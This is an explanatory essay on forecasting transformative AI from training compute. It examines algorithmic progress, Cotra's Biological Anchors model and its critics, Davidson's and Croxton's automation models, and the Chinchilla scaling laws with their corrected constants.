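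The measured rate of progress also depends on the task and its difficulty. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate at a harder accuracy level as at AlexNet's, but they found much faster improvement in machine translation. Even for the same photographs, a later statistical estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has the compute requirement halving every 9 months instead of every 16. Newer models may also score higher because their developers trained for the test or because its questions leaked into the training data, which inflates the apparent gain.

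Recent models also use more inference compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher. It also cost more to run, because it generated many more tokens to reach its answers. Part of the reduction in training compute therefore came from shifting compute to inference.

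Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training data. Epoch AI notes that if algorithms improved tenfold a year, they would have improved a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models are built in broadly similar ways. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that the datasets mattered more. But a large earlier comparison, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. It also reported a tenfold gain from its own new dataset. Data probably explains an important part of the progress, but these comparisons don't support a millionfold gain.

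The studies also mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. By one estimate, the gain from the first reasoning models was about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. This is a reason to think recent frontier progress has been faster than threefold a year, though a single large gain doesn't establish a yearly rate.

### Gains that depend on scale

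The estimates above mostly assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute on a small run as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models. They removed known improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold saving over an LSTM, the standard type of language model before 2017, but the actual saving was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

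They then compared LSTMs with transformers, the design that replaced them, at a range of sizes. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data, whose benefit also grows with scale, contributed a factor of 3.7, and other improvements contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400, within a factor of seven of the 2024 estimate. In logarithmic terms, the two gains that depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

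A single new algorithm can look like steady invention if its advantage grows with compute. Suppose that loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) with an old algorithm and C^(−b) with a new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. Ignoring constant factors, the old algorithm needs C^(b/a) compute to match the new one trained with C, so the new algorithm reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^(b/a − 1). If b/a is 1.25, this factor rises tenfold whenever C rises 10,000-fold. A researcher who compares each year's largest model with the old algorithm will therefore measure algorithmic progress every year as training compute grows, even if nobody has invented anything since the new algorithm appeared.

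The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Effective compute is not well defined in that case, because two forecasters can choose different baselines and correctly report different growth for the same models.

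*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the standard method of multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency is wrong. In its extreme example, ability rises in proportion to the level of the algorithms only while that level is below training compute. Beyond that point, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute.

The experiments are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. Gundlach and colleagues trained no LSTM with more than about 10^17 FLOP, so their estimate for 2023 extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change that estimate a lot, and few researchers have tried to find the best settings for large LSTMs. The older data don't resolve the question either. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these fitted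 almost as well as their preferred version. Epoch AI adds that models have recently become more capable without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

The problem is manageable for forecasts a few years ahead if compute keeps growing at its past rate, because the combined trend then includes any gains from scale, even if nobody can separate them from gains due to new ideas. It is much riskier to assume that algorithms will keep improving at the old rate after compute growth slows.

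### Compute for finding better algorithms

Researchers also need compute to discover which ideas work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments can also make a good idea look bad. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, so a laboratory limited to small experiments might have rejected it. If developers have to test ideas on large models, slower growth in computing power will delay new algorithms as well as larger training runs.

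Past progress also relied on rising investment. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think this growth was probably important in sustaining the rate of progress they measured. A forecaster who extends that rate while holding budgets flat assumes that each researcher and chip will become steadily more productive.

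A shortage of compute might instead lead researchers to look for different kinds of algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that with fixed compute they might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Better training data could also improve models without larger runs. Algorithmic progress would then continue, though probably more slowly than if developers could test every promising idea at a larger scale.

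### How the rate changes the wait

Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic progress is threefold a year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year and takes about 5.6 years to grow a millionfold (log(1,000,000) / log(12)). The table also includes a case in which physical compute grows only 1.5-fold a year from the start, about the rate that cheaper chips alone would provide.

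| Algorithmic progress when compute grows 4x a year | Wait if compute grows 4x | Wait if compute grows 1.5x and algorithms keep their rate | Wait if compute grows 1.5x and algorithms slow with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x a year | 8.4 years | 20.7 years | 28.7 years |
| 3x a year | 5.6 years | 9.2 years | 19.0 years |
| 6x a year | 4.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |

If compute grows fourfold a year, raising annual algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 3-fold shortens the wait by 2.8 years, and raising it to 6-fold shortens it by another 1.2 years. Cotra's original forecast covered a larger gap, and Epoch AI suggests that it may have been more than a decade too late because it underestimated algorithmic progress.

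In the last column, the whole algorithmic gain is a power of compute, as in the algebra above. Algorithms that improve threefold a year while compute grows fourfold would then improve only about 1.4-fold a year if compute growth slowed to 1.5-fold, and the wait would be 19 years instead of 9.2. The actual wait is probably between the two, because some improvements, such as better data, can help at any scale. In a slowdown, the wait can therefore depend more on whether algorithmic progress depends on compute than on whether that progress had been threefold or sixfold a year.

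## Combining the parts into one forecast: the Biological Anchors model and how it fared

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model combines the parts described so far: a compute requirement based on biology, trends in prices and budgets, and an allowance for better algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by Scott Alexander, Open Philanthropy asked her in 2020 to work out when human-level AI would arrive. For each year, the model estimates the chance that someone could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, which Cotra thought might raise world economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. Her median estimate for its arrival was about 2050.

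### Six estimates of the compute requirement

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered six hypotheses about how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. The three that she trusted most start from the size of the brain and use the formula

training compute = F × H × D.

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person has in one second. D is the number of training examples. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds each example takes. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at every word, so its horizon is about a second, but a model that learns to run a company may not get feedback on a decision for months.

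For a medium horizon, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. The brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra guessed that an artificial system would need ten times as much, so F is 10^16.
2. Existing networks perform 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second when they run at human speed. Dividing F by about 30 gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.
3. The number of examples rises with the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8. Trends in existing models suggest that 3 × 10^14 parameters need about 10^13 examples.
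4. If each example takes 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, training takes 10^16 × 32,000 × 10^13 = 3.2 × 10^33 FLOP.

Cotra's own median for this horizon is 3 × 10^34. It is probably higher because she combined whole probability distributions instead of single values.

Horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and used short, medium and long ranges with midpoints of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year. This choice alone moves the median requirement from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. A customer-service system could probably be trained with a short horizon, because most of its training would teach it ordinary language and each reply depends mainly on what the caller has just said. An AI that can learn an unfamiliar profession over several months might need a long one, since humans acquired that ability through evolution,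 which produces only one result per generation.

Real training would probably mix horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the assumed mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, developers devote a fixed share of the training data to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

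The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed and a horizon of years, but assumes the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact model. Mice have genomes of about the same size, and by this reasoning a mouse-sized model that learns new games quickly would have cost only about $2 million to train. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn this way.

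The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in its first 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because artificial systems learn much more slowly than children. GPT-3 had read the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated all the computation in the nervous systems of animals since the first neurons. She assumed a population of 10^21 creatures that each performed about 10^4 FLOP per second, like a nematode worm. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP per second for 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^41 FLOP. That is the figure in Cotra's report, although *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives it as 10^45.

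### Weighting the estimates

Some of these hypotheses implied that companies could already have trained a transformative model. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and many companies could have paid for a much larger run if they had expected it to succeed. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

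She then weighted each hypothesis by her probability that it described the workable route needing the least computing power. The table also shows how fast she expected better algorithms to reduce each requirement and the largest total reduction she allowed by 2100.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100x |
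| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | about 100x |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000x |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000x |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000x |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000x |
| None of these | higher | 10% | – | – |

The three hypotheses that require the least computing power have 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon hypothesis brings the total to 65%. The median of the combined distribution therefore lies near the medium-horizon estimate, roughly twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of the time. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the hypotheses held.

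The weights are Cotra's judgements, and she says other people's may reasonably differ. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or less would be enough, but could see how someone might say one in three.

### The growth trends

Cotra expected the cost of the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until about 2040. After that, spending would approach a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP and grow only as fast as that country's economy. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, which is a 32% annual gain in FLOP per dollar.

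For algorithms, she started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had found for image recognition. She assumed slower progress of 22% to 41% a year, because researchers can tune their methods directly to a fixed test but not to a transformative system that nobody has built.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* divides the model's projected gain of about 10^13 over the largest projects of 2020 into factors of about 10^6 from spending, 10^3.5 from cheaper computing and 10^3.5 from better algorithms. These figures apply to around 2050, since a price that halves every 2.5 years takes 29 years to fall by a factor of 10^3.5. Half of the spending gain, in orders of magnitude, occurs by 2025, when spending rises from $1 million to $1 billion. The model's growth is therefore very uneven, and a single yearly rate can only approximate it.

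### The probabilities

With Cotra's preferred inputs, the chance that someone could afford the necessary training run was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023). The chance reached 50% around 2052.

These are probabilities that the compute will be affordable, so Cotra had to make a further judgement to date transformative AI. It could come later if developers lacked suitable training data, struggled to make the system reliable or faced new regulation. It could come earlier if someone found a cheaper route, or if a system that was superhuman at some tasks and poor at others had a transformative effect. She guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050, though she also found medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

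### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain's computation has no causal connection to the date when researchers will build AI, because they will probably use computing power very differently than the brain does. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will use 20 watts.

He also expected researchers to find new methods. If the methods of 2020 needed another thirty years of hardware growth, many talented people would have strong reasons and plenty of time to find better ones. A forecast that allows only for steady improvements to existing methods would then give too late a date.

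Karnofsky replied that much of this criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made, especially about how closely her compute estimates determined the arrival date. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on compute. He thought hardware explained more of the past progress, because the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy objected that even a constant number of researchers keeps producing new algorithms. She asked whether anyone believed that old game-playing methods could match AlphaGo if given a reasonable advantage in compute.

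Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, offered evidence from chess. With modern algorithms, someone could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. With modern hardware, the same victory would have cost far less than a thousandth as much. But software seemed much more important for reaching the level that programs played at by 2015, because giving the old programs more computing power hardly helped. How much hardware matters relative to software therefore depends on whether the new hardware only has to match an old level of performance or reach a new one. Transformative AI would require a new level, so the chess example considerably strengthens Kosoy's objection.

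So far, progress has come mostly from the methods Cotra expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that no change since 2020 has been large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted. The nearest candidate is step-by-step reasoning with much more inference compute, which changed how OpenAI scaled GPT-5 but still relies on large neural networks.

Yudkowsky's conclusion about timing looks better than his prediction of a new paradigm. He expected AI well before the 2050s, either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or because a new method would overtake them. Alexander credits him with this reasoning, although it doesn't give a date and so is harder to prove wrong than Cotra's forecast.

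### Objections to the growth rates

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model's result depended almost entirely on the continuation of Moore's law, because even a very large requirement eventually becomes affordable if computing keeps getting cheaper. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* answers that this is one of many background assumptions, and that the model is still useful for calculating when the requirement will be met. Of the 13 orders of magnitude in the split above, cheaper computing provided only 3.5 and spending provided 6. Without any fall in prices, though, the largest run around 2050 would have reached only about 3 × 10^32 effective FLOP, a hundredth of what the medium-horizon anchor requires.

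Nostalgebraist's passing remark about algorithms turned out to matter more. Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* also noted that she had put most of her effort into the distribution of compute requirements and relatively little into the growth rates.

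Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. Suppose physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year and, together with better algorithms, must close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. This takes about 21 years if algorithms improve by 30% a year, and about 13 if they improve threefold a year. A forecaster in 2020 who gave both rates some weight would have put much more probability on the early 2030s than one who used only the slower rate.

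Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, show how much the growth rates matter. About 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, predicted quantities close to Cotra's inputs. Hadshar put their median answers into the model but kept Cotra's compute requirements. The chance that the required compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved to about 2090.

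| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The difference in spending growth had the largest effect. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, but their question covered only image recognition.

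By 2023 a single training run had already cost more than they expected for 2024. Both they and Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. Epoch AI later put the training cost of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, at about $400 million. Cotra's figure was 2.5 times as high, and theirs was less than an eleventh of that cost. Her spending forecast was one of the best parts of the model, but a cautious reader in 2020 would have found it the hardest part to believe, because it required budgets to rise a thousandfold in five years.

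### Bounds on the date, and Cotra's 2022 update

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him. He still finds the method useful because it can put limits on the date without identifying the year. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP would be enough. Anyone who accepts this and expects computing to keep getting much cheaper has a reason to doubt that AI is centuries away.

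Her evidence was that machine learning already seemed far less wasteful than evolution. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than animals' nervous systems performed in one second during the era of the earliest animals with neurons, which resembled tiny jellyfish. She also noted that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need.

*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether 10^41 FLOP is an upper limit. The estimate covers animals' nervous systems but not the environment they lived in. A developer repeating evolution would also have to simulate an environment, which would take far more computing resources than storing text or running a simple video game. The evolution anchor is therefore a plausible high estimate rather than a strict limit.

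Karnofsky suggests treating the method as a limit on how late AI might arrive, which leaves open how early it might come. The model now looks weakest in giving only an 8% chance of affordable compute by 2030. A reader who followed Karnofsky's suggestion would have been right to plan for AI this century, but could easily have neglected the next ten years.

Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Hadshar lists several corrections Cotra made to the hardware inputs. Nvidia's A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the V100, her reference chip, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had assumed, and developers now achieved about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. If the corrections are independent, they raise computation per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13. Cotra also became less confident that there would be a $1 billion training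 run by 2025. The hardware corrections therefore probably explain only part of the ten-year change.

### Alexander's retrospective

In the illustration based on *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes under 12 years at 10.7-fold a year, instead of nearly 22 years at the expected 3.6-fold. The higher rate is from John Croxton's 2025 review. Most of the difference comes from algorithmic progress, which Croxton put at 200% a year and Cotra had expected to be about 30%. If the expected 3.6-fold rate includes that 30%, correcting only the algorithmic figure shortens the wait to about 13 years, while correcting only the growth in physical compute shortens it to about 18.

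The illustration's 22-year wait, counted from 2020, ends in 2042, ten years before the median forecast of Cotra's model. Closing the same gap by 2052 would require average growth of 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold rate that Croxton found in a later version of the model. Alexander also uses 3.6-fold for the measured growth of physical compute, which makes it harder to tell what he means by the expected rate. At 2.5-fold growth the wait would be about 30 years, so the original growth assumptions were probably further from observed growth than his comparison suggests.

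The same method can show how far recent models are from the anchors. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, matching it with 2020 methods would have taken about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, twelve times the lifetime anchor's median. World economic growth hasn't risen anywhere near 30% a year, so that median was probably too low. The next table extends the trend of 10.7-fold growth a year from Grok 4 to the other anchors. It leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic gains, and growth that fast is very unlikely to continue into the late 2030s.

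| Anchor | Reached if growth stays at 10.7x a year | Reached if growth falls to 2.5x in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2027 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2029 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2030 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2034 | 2040 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2047 |

Crossing the ten orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and evolution anchors takes ten years at the faster rate, or twenty if the rate slows starting in mid-2030.

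Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each training example. Alexander considers the anchor with a horizon of seconds ruled out because AI systems can already complete tasks that take people much longer, but his evidence measures the length of task a finished model can do. A model trained largely to predict the next word has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, yet it can complete tasks of several hours, which is some evidence for her short-horizon hypothesis. It is too early to reject that hypothesis, because its median requirement of 10^31 FLOP is still nearly a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4.

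### Davidson's model of automation

Cotra's model assumes that growth continues until the necessary training run becomes affordable. It leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development before then. Tom Davidson published an extension in 2023 that adds this feedback:

1. The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can perform, weighted by their economic value in 2020.
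2. AI that can do some research tasks adds to the human effort on chips and algorithms, so both improve faster.
3. When AI can do enough work to make its economic potential obvious, companies and governments invest much more in chips and research.
4. Better algorithms, better chips and larger budgets increase the effective compute of the next training run, and AI can perform more tasks.

A task counts as automatable if organisations would profit from using AI for it and could make the necessary changes within a year. The model therefore includes the cost of running AI but no delay before companies adopt it.

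Davidson's central estimate was that full automation would require about 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Going from 1% to 20% of tasks would take two orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% would take four more. If this gap is wide, partly automated research has years to speed up progress, but if it is very narrow, AI goes from having little economic effect to doing almost everything before this feedback has time to build up.

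The strength of the feedback also depends on how much algorithms improve with more research. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.4^1.25, or about 3, each year.

Alexander reports that this extension moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Croxton gives about 2040 for full automation in the original version. The feedback therefore brought the date forward by roughly a decade, even with growth assumptions that proved far too low.

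### Croxton's recalculation

One of Croxton's two changes to Davidson's model in 2025 was to raise the assumed growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's estimates that physical compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms were improving threefold. This change alone moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

He also lowered the compute requirement for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32. He judged that late-2024 systems such as OpenAI's o1 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that they had about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. He then applied Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation. The lower requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

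The waiting-time formula gives similar results without any feedback. Starting from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2024, compute growing 12-fold a year would reach 10^36 in about 8.3 years, in early 2033, and 2 × 10^32 in 4.9 years, in late 2029. So even with the corrected growth rate, the lower requirement brings the date forward by more than three years.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes Croxton's date of around 2030 to Epoch AI's numbers, but they account for only part of the change. The rest depends on his estimate of 2.5%, which nobody has measured directly. Croxton pointed to METR's finding that late-2024 systems matched human researchers who had about four hours for an engineering task, but people given more time improved much more than the AI did. He recognised that this estimate was the more debatable of the two changes and considered values from 1% to 10%.

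In Croxton's aggressive scenario, late-2024 systems could automate 10% of research tasks, the gap to full automation is 4.5 orders of magnitude, and AI can do every task by the end of 2026. That date is less than three months away and is almost certainly too early. In his conservative scenario, late-2024 systems could automate only 1% of tasks, the gap is eight orders of magnitude, and growth slows sharply, which delays full automation until about 2036. Each scenario combines several favourable or unfavourable assumptions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the share of tasks automated at the start.

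### One bad input or an unsound method

Alexander thinks the method was largely sound. AI improved through larger training runs, budgets grew enormously, and researchers could usefully express gains from better algorithms as a multiple of compute. He argues that with a better figure for algorithmic progress, the model would have given a valuable forecast several years early. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the AI 2027 scenario, recalls that soon after Cotra's spreadsheet appeared, he adjusted each parameter to his own views and got a median of around 2030.

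Critics count Kokotajlo's result against the model because, if the same spreadsheet can produce 2030 or 2050, users may choose the inputs that match the date they already believe. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people often fit models to their expectations. A model can still help people see exactly where they disagree. This one drew attention to algorithmic progress, which researchers could then measure, although their results still differ widely.

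The critics also object to the way Cotra combined her estimates. Rough calculations often work because independent errors partly cancel. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. But Cotra's horizon length alone spans nine orders of magnitude, and averaging the hypotheses doesn't help if none of them describes how developers will build the system. The critics take the nematode calculation as a sign that the process no longer addressed the question. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel and that using the medium-horizon anchor alone barely changes the result. This means the median depends little on the extreme anchors, but it gives no independent reason to believe the medium-horizon anchor.

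Both sides mostly treat a date in the 2050s as refuted, even though it is still decades away. Their evidence is faster growth in effective compute, rapid gains in ability and newer forecasts. This is strong evidence that Cotra's growth rates were too low. But the claim that her method was otherwise sound also depends on her compute requirement, which is untested because nobody has yet trained a transformative model.

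Croxton's lower requirement is fairly close to Cotra's. If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2022, his 2 × 10^32 FLOP equals about 2 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods, roughly a seventeenth of her medium-horizon median. At recent growth rates, that difference amounts to little more than a year of progress. But his figure also depends on biology, because Davidson based the gap of six orders of magnitude partly on how animals' abilities change with brain size.

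## Translating compute into ability: what scaling laws predict

Davidson drew on comparisons with animal brains because no known law connects training compute to the share of human work an AI can do. Established scaling laws predict loss, a model's average error when it guesses the next token of unseen text. To get from these laws to a date, a forecaster has to make three predictions, each harder than the last: how far loss will fall, how well a model with that loss will score on tests, and how much useful work that model will do.

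### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a power law. Each doubling of model size cut the loss by about 5%, provided the model had enough training text. Using ten times the compute cut it by about 11% if the developer divided the compute well between model size and text. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers expected larger models to keep improving, but noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

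"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

This advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They traced part of the error to the learning rate, which controls how much a model adjusts its parameters at each step and should shrink towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used one fixed schedule for every run. Partway through a long schedule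 the adjustments are still large, so the loss at that point is worse than it would be at the end of a short run with its own schedule. This biased the comparison towards larger models.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. In an earlier forecast, 73 forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, which Chinchilla beat more than a year early. Ho and colleagues calculated that the new division of compute between parameters and data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for the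 largest models of 2022.

### Calculating a loss

The law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

L is the predicted loss per token, measured in nats. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A / N^α is the penalty for using a finite model, and B / D^β is the penalty for training on finite text. A and B set the size of these penalties, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

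For Chinchilla the calculation is:

1. The size penalty is 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 0.083.
2. The text penalty is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.163.
3. The loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 nats means that the model gave the actual next token a geometric mean probability of e^(−1.94), or about 14%.

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With ten times as much compute, a developer who follows the equal-growth rule multiplies both model size and training text by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties for limited size and limited text fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.86. The avoidable part of the loss shrinks by 29%, but the total falls by only 4%, and the average probability of the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

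### Correcting the constants

The law's form has held up better than its published constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, then refitted the formula. Their constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

| Model | Loss with published constants | Loss with corrected constants |
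|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Unlimited size and text | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Two signs had suggested an error. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that the team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them, and it had done fewer than 500. The published constants also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's other two methods and Chinchilla itself used about 20. One cause was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other, as the original team confirmed, was that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit restores the ratio of 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the practical guidance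 sound. Fitting is still partly a matter of judgement, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure's starting values as entirely heuristic.

The losses predicted from the two sets of constants differ by only 0.04 for Chinchilla, but by 0.08 for a model with 850 times as much compute, about the amount used to train Grok 4. At that scale, another tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than 0.03 under the published formula, so the two fits differ by more than the improvement a forecaster wants to predict.

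The ratio of 20 also minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train a small model on far more text than this ratio implies, because a small model is cheaper to run. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have different losses by design.

### Predicting the loss of a larger run

Laboratories avoid some of these problems by fitting a law to their own small models and using the same methods for the large one. In the best-known case, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without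 using partial results. OpenAI reports "high accuracy" and shows the prediction on a graph, but gives no numerical error.

Later tests do report prediction errors. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a Hoffmann-type law to small models of particle-physics data and predicted the loss of five models with up to 113 times as much compute. The largest error was 0.66%. Small percentage errors matter because loss changes so slowly with compute. In the Chinchilla example, a 1% error in the loss is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of nearly two.

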